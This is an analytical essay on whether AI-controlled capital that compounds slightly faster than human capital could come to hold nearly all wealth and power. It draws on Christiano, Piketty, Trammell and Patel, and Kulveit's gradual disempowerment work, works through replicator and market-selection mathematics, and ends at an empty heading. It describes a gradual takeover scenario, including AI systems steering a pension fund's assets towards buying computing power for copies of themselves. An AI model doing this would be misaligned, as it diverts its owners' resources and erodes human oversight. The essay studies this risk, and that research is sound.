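# Compounding growth gaps and the share of wealth and power controlled by AI

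## The argument and the terms it uses

When two fortunes grow at different rates for long enough, the faster-growing one eventually makes up nearly all of their combined value, however small it was at the start. Several economists and AI researchers have applied this arithmetic to the whole world. Suppose artificial intelligence (AI) systems come to control some of the world's capital and use it for their own ends. If that capital keeps growing even slightly faster than the capital humans control, the AI-controlled share of all wealth approaches 100%, even without war or theft. Power may then shift to AI systems too.

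Suppose the world's wealth is 100 units, with 99 under human control and one under AI control, and that human wealth grows by 3% a year and AI-controlled wealth by 5%. (Both rates are invented for illustration.) After a century, humans hold about 1,900 units and AI systems about 130, which is 6.5% of the total. The two holdings are equal after 239 years, and after 500 years AI systems control more than 99% of the wealth.

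In this example, human wealth grows by 3% every year and by year 500 is about 2.6 million times what it was, but humans' share of total wealth shrinks. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, draw a similar distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people stay rich while their share of economic influence shrinks. A relative loss can turn into an absolute one if humans and AI systems bid for the same scarce resource. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, mentions that AI systems might price humans out of energy, although he expects people to live much better during the transition than they do now.

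### Terms

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, uses "capital" for anything other than labour that helps production, from a barber's scissors to a factory's machines. Wealth is the value of everything a person or group owns, minus debts. The two terms differ in some cases (a painting on a wall is wealth but produces nothing), but they are interchangeable for most of the argument.

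The return on capital is what a unit of capital earns in a year, before its owner consumes anything. The growth rate of a fortune is what remains of that return after consumption, taxes and gifts. The saving rate is the share of income that the owner reinvests. An owner who earns 8% and spends a quarter of that income has a saving rate of three quarters, and her wealth grows by 6%. One fortune can therefore outgrow another even if both owners invest equally well. If an AI system and a human both earn 8%, and the AI system reinvests everything while the human spends half, the AI system's fortune grows by 8% a year and the human's by 4%. The growth gap is the difference between those rates, here four percentage points a year. The cumulative gap is the growth gap added up over the years.

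A group's wealth share is its wealth divided by total wealth. This differs from the capital share, which is the part of all income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers. Trammell and Patel put the capital share at 20 to 40 percent for the developed world historically. Machines that replaced all labour could push it to 100 percent while humans still owned every machine, so a rising capital share is not by itself evidence that AI systems are gaining wealth.

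AI-controlled capital means assets whose use AI systems decide in practice, in pursuit of their own ends, whoever the legal owner is. An AI system that runs a pension fund's trading and passes the proceeds to the pensioners directs capital but does not control it in this sense. If the same system began to steer the fund towards some purpose of its own, such as buying computing power to run more copies of itself, the assets would be AI-controlled even though the pensioners still legally owned them. Whether an AI system could also be the legal owner is a separate question. If obedient machines make a billionaire richer, that is a case of human inequality, and her wealth does not count as AI-controlled.

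### The premises

Set out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. Some capital is AI-controlled.
2. That capital grows faster than human-controlled capital, and the cumulative gap has no upper limit.
3. Taxes and transfers do not offset the gap.
4. Property rights hold for long enough.
5. A share of wealth brings a share of power.

Premises 1 to 4 yield the conclusion about wealth, and premise 5 turns it into a conclusion about power.

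The argument needs only a very small amount of capital to be AI-controlled. Cutting the AI systems' starting share in the example from 1% to a hundredth of 1% delays the point at which the two sides draw level by about 240 years but does not change the end state. The argument depends far more on the growth gap, and persistence is a harder condition to meet than speed. Suppose the gap starts at two points and halves every ten years. It never reaches zero, but it adds up to only 40 points over all time, so a 1% share never rises above about 1.5%.

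The effect of a tax depends on its design as much as its level. A tax that takes the same fraction of everyone's wealth slows the growth of human and AI wealth equally, so the gap between their growth rates stays the same unless the government gives the proceeds mainly to humans. The example also assumes that property rights stay secure for the 239 years AI systems need to reach even half of all wealth. In that time, states might confiscate AI holdings and stop the compounding, or AI systems might confiscate human holdings and increase their share without it.

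Whether wealth brings power depends on what an owner can do with her capital. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) distinguish between receiving income from capital and controlling it. By AGI they mean artificial general intelligence with robotics to match. A citizen who lives on a basic income from the state receives part of what the machines produce but has no say over them beyond her vote in elections, while a shareholder with voting rights has more control. They also raise the possibility that, in a world of self-replicating autonomous drones, the wealthiest could easily turn their resources into undue political influence. They have human owners in mind, but the same concern would apply if the owners were AIs.

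### Christiano's model of accumulation

The mechanism goes back at least to a blog post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014). In the post's first model, which Christiano calls naive, the world produces next year's resources mostly from this year's, and whoever controls the resources now controls what they produce. Christiano attributes control to values rather than people, so a set of values controls a resource if somebody is using the resource to serve those values. If everyone reinvested everything, the world would grow and the distribution would stay the same. If some values favour spending now, their share falls, until the most patient values hold the great majority of resources. A set of values that received a windfall of 1% of the world's resources could therefore keep that share for a very long time.

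Christiano gives four reasons why the real world looks nothing like this. They all stem from the fact that people are the most important resource and nobody can own the next generation of them. He argues that none of the four reasons would hold if machines could replace human workers.

| Why shares do not persist today | What machine intelligence would change |
|---|---|
| Each generation has only a loose and unpredictable influence on the values of the next | Owners, or earlier machines, could probably set the values of new machines directly |
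| A holder of 1% of capital collects only about 0.3% of world output, because most output goes to wages | The same holder would own about 1% of the machines and collect 1% of what their labour earns |
| States tax or confiscate large fortunes | Machines might win political representation, and politics would then have no particular tendency to shrink the values they share |
| Owners die, and their successors and managers want somewhat different things | An owner could build a manager with exactly her values, and copies of it could serve indefinitely |

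The entries differ in strength. The point about wages follows almost directly once machines do the work. The point about politics depends on machines gaining something like equal representation. Christiano thinks there is a good chance of this in at least some states, but a human electorate that refused it could continue to tax. The point about values assumes that owners can give their machines the values they choose. If the owners fail, the resources would serve whatever the machines value instead, which is how AI-controlled capital could arise in his model.

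He considers the objection that owners never capture everything their capital produces, because some of it goes to lucky strangers. He answers that in a world of machines these strangers are also a kind of capital, so a shrewd owner of x% of the world's resources will own x% of them too.

Christiano concluded that the arrival of machine intelligence might fix the distribution of influence for a very long time, and that much of that influence might pass to "machines with alien values" during the transition. He called this plausible though very far from certain. His model explains why a share, once gained, would last, and why owners who consume little would pull ahead of those who consume a lot. It does not give AI systems faster growth than equally patient humans.

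### Piketty, and Trammell and Patel

The idea that inherited fortunes tend to outgrow everything else became famous recently through Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). In Trammell and Patel's summary, without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a large war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. The rich save a larger fraction of their income and earn higher returns. Piketty's evidence on returns includes American university endowments between 1980 and 2010, among which those that started larger earned higher returns.

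The book's best-known formula, r > g, compares the rate of return on capital with the growth rate of the economy. It is easily confused with the growth gap, which compares two groups of owners. If an owner earns 5% on her wealth in an economy growing at 2%, and spends three fifths of that income, her wealth grows by 2% and only keeps pace with the economy, even though r is well above g. Piketty has written that he does not regard r > g as the only or even the primary tool for forecasting inequality in this century. He treats it as one important force alongside institutional change and political shocks.

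Trammell, an economist, and Patel, who hosts a podcast, think Piketty's account is wrong about the past but expect it to hold in the future. They argue that as long as production needs workers, accumulating capital lowers its return and raises wages, so accumulation by the rich tends to correct itself. Full automation, the state in which human labour is no longer necessary for producing what people value, would end this correction. If everyone from then on paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction, earned the same return and had no shocks to their wealth, inequality would stay fixed at some high level. They suggest a Gini index of 0.95 for income, on a scale from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person has everything). The highest recorded national figure is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

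They expect wealth to keep concentrating, because the rich will probably go on saving more and some of the best investments are open only to large private investors. Without a global, highly progressive tax on capital, almost everything would eventually belong to people who were among the richest at the transition, or to their heirs, and specifically to those among them who saved most and invested for long-run growth.

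All of these people are human. AI systems appear in the essay as capital, as entrepreneurs that somebody owns and bequeaths, and as investment advisers that anyone with the same budget can hire, but not as owners with purposes of their own. In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, Patel does treat them as economic actors, and he argues that humanity's whole stake in the future depends on whether present laws, contracts and property rights survive.

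### From rich humans to AI owners

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied within a week. In *Dos Capital* he accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises ("basic math") and then lists the premises, including several that the essay leaves unstated. The stated ones, on his reading, are that AI helps to lock in a stable world in which wealth passes to descendants; that returns on capital are high, and higher for large investors; that AI and robots can truly substitute for all labour; and that governments do not redistribute much. He marks four others as implicit:

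- the universe continues to support humanity and lets it thrive;
- humans remain the primary holders of capital;
- humans stay in control of their decisions and invest more or less rationally, in a world where other minds overmatch theirs;
- everyone respects private property claims indefinitely and at unlimited scale.

To make sense of the essay's proposals on tax, he later adds a working human government that can collect taxes, including taxes on capital. He also adds, with a question mark, some form of democratic control over that government.

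Trammell and Patel assume that humans remain the primary holders of capital. Without that assumption, which Mowshowitz drops, their reasoning about who pulls ahead also applies to AI systems that own capital. He argues that the best returns would go to AI systems instructed, directly or indirectly, to seek them, so AI systems would end up with all the capital if the law let them own it. If the law forbade it, they would find it very hard to operate and transact. This argument is rather hasty, because an AI system that earns an excellent return on a human's money leaves the human richer unless the system keeps part of the proceeds, and Mowshowitz doesn't estimate how much it would keep. His serious objection is that wealth turns into power, not that inequality is bad in itself. He would gladly be a thousand times richer and free of ageing while somebody else owned galaxies, provided the politics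 stayed stable. Patel finds that degree of inequality hard to justify in itself.

Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, raised the same issue in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, writing that the human share of capital goes to roughly zero by default. He credited Millidge, whose essay had appeared a year and a half earlier. Before Millidge's essay, the economist Robin Hanson had already described the concern as well known in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, where he wrote of the worry that paid AI systems could save, accumulate and eventually together hold most capital.

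Millidge compares future humans to the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital at the start of the Industrial Revolution and lost its dominance within one or two centuries. He argues that if incumbents let even 1% of value leak to newcomers in each round of growth, their share declines geometrically. At that rate it would halve in 69 rounds, provided nothing leaks back. He also disputes, in effect, Christiano's answer about lucky strangers. He argues that owners can't hold a share of everything, because most of the growth in an economic upheaval comes from new firms that outsiders can't buy into.

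Kulveit has since extended this criticism to economic modelling in general. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, from February 2026, he points out that standard models trace all value back to human consumption and take property rights as given, and that AI systems with capital and goals of their own would undermine both assumptions. In the discussion below the post, he puts the chance that Trammell's implicit assumptions hold at around one in a hundred, which is a personal judgement.

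Some economists have begun to model AI systems as owners of capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) contains a scenario in which the fraction of all physical capital owned by AI systems approaches 1 as human cognitive work becomes negligible compared with that of machines. Inequality among the remaining human owners, which is Trammell and Patel's whole subject, may stay fairly limited in that scenario.

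## How a gap in growth rates changes shares

Let H be all human-controlled wealth and A all AI-controlled wealth. Suppose for now that they grow at constant rates g_H and g_A. The growth gap is g = g_A − g_H, so a gap of five percentage points a year is g = 0.05.

After t years, AI wealth is A₀e^(g_A t) and human wealth is H₀e^(g_H t). A₀ and H₀ are the starting amounts, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Dividing the first by the second gives the ratio of AI to human wealth:

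A/H = (A₀/H₀) × e^(gt)

The growth rates affect shares only through the difference between them. Shares follow the same path whether human wealth grows by 3% and AI wealth by 5%, or human wealth by 30% and AI wealth by 32%.

The AI share s is A divided by A + H. Differentiating it gives

ds/dt = g × s × (1 − s)

The left side is the speed at which the AI share rises. On the right, s is the AI share and 1 − s is the human share. *Widening Disparity and its Suppression in a Stochastic Replicator Model* (Sakaguchi, 2016) derives the same equation for two competitors whose growth rates may vary from moment to moment.

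The product s(1 − s) is small when either side holds very little, so the AI share follows an S-shaped curve over time. With a gap of five percentage points, a 1% share gains about 0.05 percentage points a year, a 50% share gains 1.25, and a 99% share gains about 0.05. A share of exactly zero stays at zero, so the argument applies only if AI controls some capital at the start. If g is negative, the AI share shrinks along the same curve in reverse.

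The ratio A/H, which works like betting odds, is often easier to think about than the share. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay about national output rather than wealth, mentions that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold in the Industrial Revolution. It suggests that a similar rise would take the United States from about 25% to about 70%. Multiplying odds of 1 to 3 by eight gives 8 to 3, which is a share of 73%, whereas multiplying the 25% share itself by eight would give an impossible 200%.

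The share equation applies even when total wealth doesn't grow. Sakaguchi's model holds the total constant, and the faster competitor still gains share at the same speed. If the world had a fixed 100 units of wealth and AI systems began with one of them, a five-point gap in growth rates would leave humans with 50 units after 92 years and one unit after 184. A ceiling on total wealth therefore doesn't protect the human share, and it means that humans also lose wealth in absolute terms.

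### How long it takes

If AI holds 1% of all wealth, the ratio of its wealth to everyone else's is 1 to 99. For AI to hold half, that ratio has to grow 99-fold, which takes ln(99)/g years, or about 4.6/g, where ln is the natural logarithm and g is the gap in annual growth rates. Going from half to 99% takes another 99-fold increase, and so the same amount of time.

| Growth gap, points a year | Years from 1% to 10% | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 90% | Years from 1% to 99% |
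|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 460 | 679 | 919 |
| 2 | 120 | 230 | 340 | 460 |
| 5 | 48 | 92 | 136 | 184 |
| 20 | 12 | 23 | 34 | 46 |

These times assume continuous growth. The earlier example with rates of 3% and 5% took 239 years to reach half, rather than 230, because it compounded growth once a year. Yearly growth of 3% and 5% corresponds to continuous rates of 2.96% and 4.88%, which are only 1.92 percentage points apart.

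The time needed to reach a given share depends only on the logarithm of the starting share, for a given growth gap. Each tenfold cut in a small starting share therefore adds about 2.3/g years to every time in the table: 230 years with a gap of one point, 46 with five points and 12 with twenty. With a five-point gap, a stake of one millionth of the world's wealth would reach half in 276 years. A 1% stake, which is ten thousand times as large, would take a third as long. Doubling the gap halves every time in the table.

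The gap is a difference in percentage points, so the same proportional advantage shifts shares faster when the economy grows faster. Suppose AI wealth always grows a tenth faster than human wealth. If human wealth grows by 5% a year, the gap is half a point and a 1% share takes 919 years to reach half. If human wealth grows by 50% a year, the gap is five points and the same shift takes 92 years. Forethought thinks it plausible that, at the limit of technology, the labour and infrastructure behind an economy could double within weeks, though its essay is openly speculative and acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. If growth did become that fast, a table in years would greatly overstate how long the shift takes.

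### Many owners

Human wealth has many owners, and AI systems with different ends would also hold separate fortunes. For any number of owners, each share changes according to

dp_i/dt = p_i × (f_i − f̄)

Here p_i is the share of owner i, f_i is the growth rate of her wealth, and f̄ is the wealth-weighted average of all owners' growth rates, which equals the growth rate of total wealth. So an owner's share grows at the growth rate of her wealth minus that of total wealth. Biologists and game theorists call this the replicator equation and use it for competing types of organism or strategy. Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, derives it in a few lines from the definition of a share. With two owners it reduces to ds/dt = g s(1 − s).

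An owner's share of total wealth rises only while her wealth grows faster than the average, weighted by wealth. That average rises over time because slow growers hold a shrinking share of the total. Schweitzer (2019), in *The law of proportionate growth and its siblings*, illustrates this with five growth rates: 10, 12.5, 15, 17.5 and 20%. Suppose that five owners with those rates each start with a fifth of the wealth. The share of the owner who grows at 17.5% rises to 26% by year 23, when the average also reaches 17.5%, and then falls. The fastest grower holds 46% in year 23, 92% after a century and more than 99% after two centuries.

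The fastest grower eventually holds almost all the wealth, even from a tiny start, because the ratio of her wealth to anyone else's keeps multiplying. A smaller start only delays this. Baez also shows that when individual growth rates are constant, the average rate rises at a speed equal to their variance, a measure of how widely they differ. The growth rate of total wealth can therefore rise even when no individual's does. In the two-pool example with rates of 3% and 5%, it climbs from 3.02% towards 5% only because the AI pool makes up a growing share of the total.

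The replicator equation also shows that treating humanity as one pool can be misleading. Suppose AI systems hold one unit of wealth and patient humans hold ten, and both grow by 5% a year. Everyone else holds 89 units, which grow by 3%. Total human wealth grows by 3.2% at the start, so the gap is 1.8 points. The gap shrinks as the patient humans come to own most of the human pool, and the AI share never rises above one eleventh, or about 9%. If the gap stayed at 1.8 points, AI systems would hold half of all wealth after about 256 years.

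For AI systems to end up with all wealth, their wealth must keep growing faster than the fastest-growing human fortunes, not just faster than the human average. If AI wealth in this example grew by 5.1% instead of 5%, its share would again approach 100%, but it would take about 2,300 years to match the wealth of the patient humans alone. The number of such humans depends largely on saving rates, which differ between owners for reasons the equation leaves out.

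A post on the forum LessWrong, *If all invested dollars are managed by agents*, applies similar reasoning to competition among AI investors. It predicts that the fastest-compounding agents will move from market to market until one conglomerate owns everything worth owning. Its main reason is that an AI-run firm can always copy its agents and so never becomes too large to manage well. I don't think the prediction follows from this alone. Copying removes one limit on a firm's size, but rival conglomerates with equally good agents would grow equally fast, so their shares would not change.

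### Gaps that fade or widen

When the gap varies over time, the ratio of AI to human wealth is its starting value multiplied by e^G, where G is the cumulative gap up to that date. The AI share approaches 100% if and only if G grows without limit, eventually passing any given number and staying above it. If G settles at a finite value, the AI share settles below 100%. If AI starts with 1% of all wealth, G has to reach 4.6 for AI to hold half and 9.2 for it to hold 99%.

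Suppose the gap starts at ten percentage points and decays at 5% a year, so that g = 0.10 × e^(−0.05t). The gap summed over all time is 0.10/0.05 = 2, so the odds grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4, from 1:99 to about 7.4:99. A 1% share therefore levels off at about 7%. With a constant ten-point gap, the same share would pass half in 46 years.

The two cases look much alike for the first decade, when a 1% share rises to 2.7% with the constant gap and to 2.2% with the fading one. Early growth figures, even very good ones, would therefore be a poor guide to the final share. With an initial gap of ten percentage points, the AI share reaches half only if the gap decays more slowly than about 2.2% a year, taking more than 32 years to halve.

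A growth gap can also shrink towards zero and still add up to an unlimited advantage over time. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) describes traders who all learn the true odds of uncertain events, but some have more unknown quantities to estimate and so learn more slowly. The faster learners' advantage in each period shrinks towards zero, while their cumulative advantage grows with the logarithm of time, which is enough to drive the slower learners out eventually. In the simplest version of the model, if the slower learners have one extra quantity to estimate, the ratio of the faster learners' wealth to theirs grows roughly as the square root of the number of periods. Increasing that ratio 99-fold would take nearly 10,000 periods, so the slower learners can be driven out too slowly to matter on any human timescale.

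Gaps can also close because each pool has its own ceiling. In one of Schweitzer's models, an owner's growth rate falls in proportion to her wealth until growth stops. If the AI pool starts out growing at 5% and the human pool at 3%, and a given amount of wealth slows both equally, AI systems end up with five eighths of the total, however much each side had at the start. A ceiling on combined wealth is different because it can slow both sides by the same amount and leave the gap unchanged.

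A Forethought essay considers the opposite case, in which a lead widens the gap. It argues that automated economies could turn output into more labour, which would speed up their growth. In its simplest model, without trade or copying, each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose one economy starts with 60 units of output and another with 40, and the larger one grows by 3% at first. The larger economy's share of their combined output reaches 86% after 30 years and passes 99% soon after year 33. Output in the formula becomes infinite a few weeks later, so no real economy could follow it to the end.

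In that model, an AI pool with 1% of the wealth would grow more slowly than the rest and lose share unless it had some other advantage. Forethought also points out that economies that trade extensively grow as a single unit. AI and human investors who trade in the same markets would be closer to that case than to two isolated economies.

### Random shocks

Growth rates fluctuate in practice, but a shock that hits both pools in the same proportion does not change their shares. If a crash takes 40% from each pool, the ratio between them stays the same, because it changes only when their growth rates differ. But if AI systems hold riskier assets and lose 50% while humans lose 30%, the ratio of AI to human wealth falls by 29%, and a five-point growth advantage for AI would take almost seven years to restore it.

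Shocks that hit competitors separately matter much more. Sakaguchi simulated 10,000 competitors whose growth rates fluctuated independently around the same average. None had a lasting advantage, but luck accumulated, and the share held by the richest 1% climbed towards 100%.

If a unit of time in his simulation is a year, each competitor's annual growth typically differs from its average by about ten percentage points. With shocks of that size, chance alone would typically create a cumulative gap of about 1.4 between two pools after a century. A steady one-point gap in growth rates would add only 1.0 over the same period and would not exceed the typical effect of luck until year 200. A five-point gap would exceed it after eight years. AI and human investors who owned many of the same assets would share most of their shocks, so luck would probably matter less between them than in the simulation.

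Random shocks can also keep shares from settling. Blume and Easley describe traders with equally good long-run prospects but different beliefs. In the simplest case, with two traders, each one's share repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 100%. The cumulative growth gap between them swings ever more widely in both directions, so it has no upper limit but does not stay high.

The rates in all these formulas are compounded rates, which can differ from average yearly returns. A fortune that gains 50% one year and loses 40% the next has an average return of 5% a year but shrinks by 10% over the two years.

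### Where the growth rates come from

The share equation is an identity, so it correctly converts growth rates into shares whatever produced those rates. Baez notes that almost any system of changing quantities fits the replicator equation, as long as the quantities stay positive, because one can divide each quantity's change by its size and call the result a growth rate. If humans gave AI systems one of their 99 units of wealth, AI wealth would double from one unit to two. This would count as very fast growth in the equation, even though the AI systems had invested no better than before.

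Blume and Easley object to economists who use replicator dynamics to model how trading rules spread by imitation without showing that people imitate in that way. They suspect that economists choose the equation mainly because game theory traditionally uses it. The objection also applies to anyone who puts a recent growth gap into the equation and treats the result as a forecast, but not to the arithmetic of wealth shares, which holds by definition. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* extrapolates current trends for its baseline assumption that AI will grow faster than human cognitive work. The paper also assumes that, without new policies, inequality within each type of asset stays constant, which leaves out growth gaps between owners of the same type of asset.

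Other models derive growth rates from behaviour. In *Asymptotically optimal strategies in a diffusion approximation of a repeated betting game* (2021), the bettors' strategies determine how their wealth grows, and their shares follow a random version of the replicator equation. One of two bettors may dominate, vanish or keep a constant share, depending on the strategies.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses the same logic of compounded growth to explain which lineages of AI systems prevail, measured by the number of running instances rather than by wealth. Helping humans uses resources that an instance could have used to replicate, so in normal times helpful instances multiply more slowly than those that serve only themselves. But instances of the same lineage share software and hardware, so they can all fail together. If humans preferentially restore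 the lineages that have helped them, some helpfulness can raise a lineage's long-run growth.

In this model, the growth rates change as the populations do. A growing AI population spreads a limited supply of human help over more instances, so each gains less from being helpful. If AI systems can recover without humans, a decline in the human population reduces the reward for helping people, which can speed up the decline. If they cannot, the decline also slows AI growth, and under the model's assumptions AI never drives the human population to zero. A growth gap between AI-controlled and human-controlled capital could likewise depend on how much the AI systems still needed from people, and a constant g would then not describe it.

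## Saving, risk and which investors end up with the wealth

If two owners earn the same return but one spends a larger share of it, their wealth grows at different rates. In 1928 the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey ended his paper *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* with the conjecture that, if people discount the future at different rates, society will divide into a thrifty class that has all it could want and an improvident class that lives at subsistence level. A discount rate measures impatience. Someone with a rate of 4% a year values a benefit next year about 4% less than the same benefit today.

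Becker (1980) proved a version of the conjecture in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*. Households in his model live forever, work for wages and foresee future prices, and each has a fixed discount rate. The return on capital falls as the amount of capital grows. In the long run the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages.

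Roughly, a household saves while the return on capital exceeds its discount rate, and spends its capital when the return is lower. Suppose one household discounts at 4% and another at 5%. While capital earns 6%, both save, which pushes the return down. Once the return drops below 5%, the less patient household starts to run down its capital, while the more patient one keeps saving until the return reaches 4%. At that return, only the more patient household still wants to own capital.

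In Becker's model, households cannot borrow against future wages, which protects the impatient ones. If they could, they would pledge more and more of their wages to the patient household, and their consumption would shrink towards zero. Full automation could also remove this protection by leaving them little wage income to live on.

Automation might also stop the return from falling. If capital earned 10% however much of it there was, both households would keep getting richer. Under a common assumption about preferences (that doubling one's consumption is always worth the same amount), each household spends a fraction of its wealth each year equal to its discount rate. The patient household's wealth then grows by 6% a year and the impatient household's by 5%. The impatient household's share still tends to zero, but the patient household takes 460 years to go from 1% of the total to half.

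Becker's result also requires discount rates that do not change with wealth. If people grew less patient as they grew richer, the leading household would eventually start spending like the others, and everyone could keep some capital. The evidence on saving gives little support to this. Trammell and Patel note that richer people tend to save more, all the way up the income distribution.

### Spending that keeps pace with wealth

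Suppose humans start with 99 units of wealth and an AI system with one, both earn 10%, and the AI system saves everything. If humans spend 2% of their wealth every year, their wealth grows at 8%, and the gap in growth rates stays at two percentage points. The AI system holds half of all wealth after 230 years and eventually nearly all of it.

Now suppose humans spend a fixed two units a year. At a 10% return, 20 units are enough to pay for that spending forever. The other 79 compound at 10%, like the AI system's single unit, so the AI share tends to 1 in 80, or 1.25%. The growth gap falls from about two percentage points in the first year to about 0.1 points after 30 years, because the fixed spending becomes a smaller fraction of human wealth as it grows.

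Most plausible cases lie between these two. The outcome depends on how much capital it would take today to pay for all future human spending, because only the capital humans own beyond that amount competes with the AI system's capital.

| Human spending (about two units in the first year) | Capital needed to pay for it | Final AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Never grows | 20 | 1.25% |
| Grows by 5% a year | 40 | 1.7% |
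| Grows by 7.5% a year | 80 | 5% |
| Stays at 2% of wealth, and so grows by 8% | 99 | 100% |

Human spending can therefore rise quickly without much effect on the final shares, as long as it rises more slowly than wealth. The historical evidence on whether it would is mixed. Rich people save a larger fraction of their income than poor people, but the economist Simon Kuznets found in the 1940s that Americans had saved a roughly constant fraction of national income since about 1870, even though incomes had multiplied.

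A fixed level of spending is safe only if returns are high enough. At a return of 2%, humans with 99 units of capital who spend 2 a year would earn 1.98 in the first year and run out after 230 years.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) considers whether humans could match any strategy by which an unaligned AI gains influence. He treats humans' lack of concern for the long run as a one-time loss of this kind. He separates each actor's preferences about the distant future from their other preferences. An actor who cares less about the distant future counts for less in the competition over it. This may give unaligned AI systems a one-time advantage, but the competition then goes on as before. In the example, humans withdraw 20 units for themselves and compete with 79.

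Wei Dai, a frequent participant in debates on AI alignment, called this "too glib" in a comment on the post. He was not sure that the advantage would occur only once. Even if it did, he argued, humanity could lose much of the future's potential value, particularly if people would, on reflection, have given the long run far more weight. The size of a one-time loss depends entirely on how much people withdraw. If an AI system starts with 1 of 100 units of wealth, it ends up with half of what is left only if humans set aside 98 of their 99 units for their own consumption. Christiano replied that he too worries about people who neglect the long-term future, and especially about people who hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seems a good idea at the time.

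Whether the loss happens once or continues depends on the form of impatience. A person with a constant discount rate of 2% spends about 2% of her wealth each year, so she keeps falling further behind an owner who saves everything. Christiano's approximation suits someone who wants a certain standard of living and the rest of her wealth to serve the distant future.

### Accuracy as well as patience

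Owners also differ in how well they forecast. Blume and Easley coined the phrase "market selection hypothesis" for the idea that markets move wealth towards people who make good decisions. Milton Friedman had used similar reasoning in 1953 to defend the assumption that firms maximise profits, arguing that firms that happened to do so would gain resources and the rest would lose them.

Traders in Blume and Easley's main model live forever. For every possible state of the world next period they can buy a security that pays one unit in that state and nothing in any other. Economists call such markets complete, because traders can bet on anything. The total amount available to consume never rises above a fixed ceiling. Each trader then has a survival index:

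survival index = ln(β) − I

Here β is her discount factor, the weight she gives to next period relative to this one. The term I measures the error in her beliefs. If p_s is the true probability of state s and q_s is the probability she assigns to it, then

I = Σ p_s × ln(p_s / q_s)

This quantity, the relative entropy, is zero if her beliefs are exactly right and positive otherwise. A trader whose index is lower than another trader's eventually consumes almost nothing.

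Suppose two equally patient traders bet on a fair coin. One correctly puts the chance of heads at 50%, and the other puts it at 60%. In the simplest version of the model, each trader consumes the same fraction of her wealth and divides the rest between heads and tails according to her beliefs. Each head multiplies the ratio of the mistaken trader's wealth to the other's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. One head and one tail together multiply the ratio by 0.96, an average logarithmic loss of about 0.0204 per flip, which matches the formula's value for I. If the traders begin with equal wealth and 100 flips produce 50 heads and 50 tails, the mistaken trader's share falls from 50% to about 11.5%.

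Patience can make up for an error of this size. Having a discount factor of 0.98 rather than 0.96 is worth about 0.0206 per period. If the correct trader had a discount factor of 0.96 and the mistaken one 0.99, the mistaken trader would end up with all the wealth. An AI owner could therefore end up with the wealth through patience alone, even with rather poor judgement, and patient humans could survive against AI investors who forecast somewhat better.

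Forecasting skill also has a limit in this model. A human who knows the coin is fair loses nothing to a machine, however intelligent, because I ≥ 0. Her losses depend on her errors and on her willingness to bet on them.

Attitudes to risk do not affect who survives in this model. If one trader's index is lower than the other's, the value she places on an extra unit of consumption rises without limit relative to the value the other trader places on it. Since nobody can consume more than the fixed ceiling, this can happen only if her consumption falls towards zero, however cautious or bold she is.

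### Where selection fails

Traders in real markets cannot bet on everything, and Blume and Easley construct an example in which this limit leaves the trader with correct beliefs with almost none of the wealth. Two people buy an asset that doubles their money each period. One of them knows this, and the other thinks that it triples. The optimist saves more because she expects higher returns, and the realist has no security with which to bet against her. Ten periods after the two have equal wealth, the realist holds 1.7% of their combined wealth. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but by the same mechanism, an AI that owned assets and overestimated future returns might accumulate more than one that estimated them correctly.

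Growth causes a different problem. In an economy that grows without limit, survival also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as a person gets richer. Economists measure this with a coefficient, γ. When γ is 1, doubling one's consumption is always worth the same amount. When γ is higher, each further doubling is worth less. If total consumption grows at rate g, Blume and Easley's index becomes, apart from a term that is the same for everyone,

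ln(β) − I − γg

In an economy that grows by 5% a year, having a γ of 2 rather than 1 puts a person at the same disadvantage as being about five points a year less patient. She expects to be much richer later, when extra consumption will mean little to her, so she spends more now. Suppose two people each have a discount rate of 2% and earn a risk-free return of 10% a year. The one with a γ of 1 spends 2% of her wealth each year, so her wealth grows by 8%, while the one with a γ of 2 spends 6%, so hers grows by only 4%.

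The earlier case, in which humans with fixed needs lost very little, differs from this one in what people want the money for. People who cared only about their own consumption, and knew they would soon have more than they could use, would have little reason to save. Fixed spending preserves the human share only if people want to accumulate wealth for some other reason, such as their descendants, a cause or power itself.

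Growth alone does not protect investors who forecast poorly. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) studies two traders with the same preferences but different beliefs. The better forecaster still wins in a growing economy if relative risk aversion, which γ measures, stays below some limit. If it rises without limit as people get richer, the worse forecaster can keep a substantial share of consumption, and in one example the two traders end up with equal shares. This is weak reassurance about competition with AI owners, because the result assumes both traders have the same preferences, and AI owners might never become so cautious.

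Even where selection works in theory, it may take too long to matter. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) models investors who are wrong about the economy's average growth rate. If everyone has the same preferences, these investors disappear in the long run, but with realistic numbers the process is "excessively slow". If preferences differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs stay far from the truth can come to dominate the market.

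### How much risk to take

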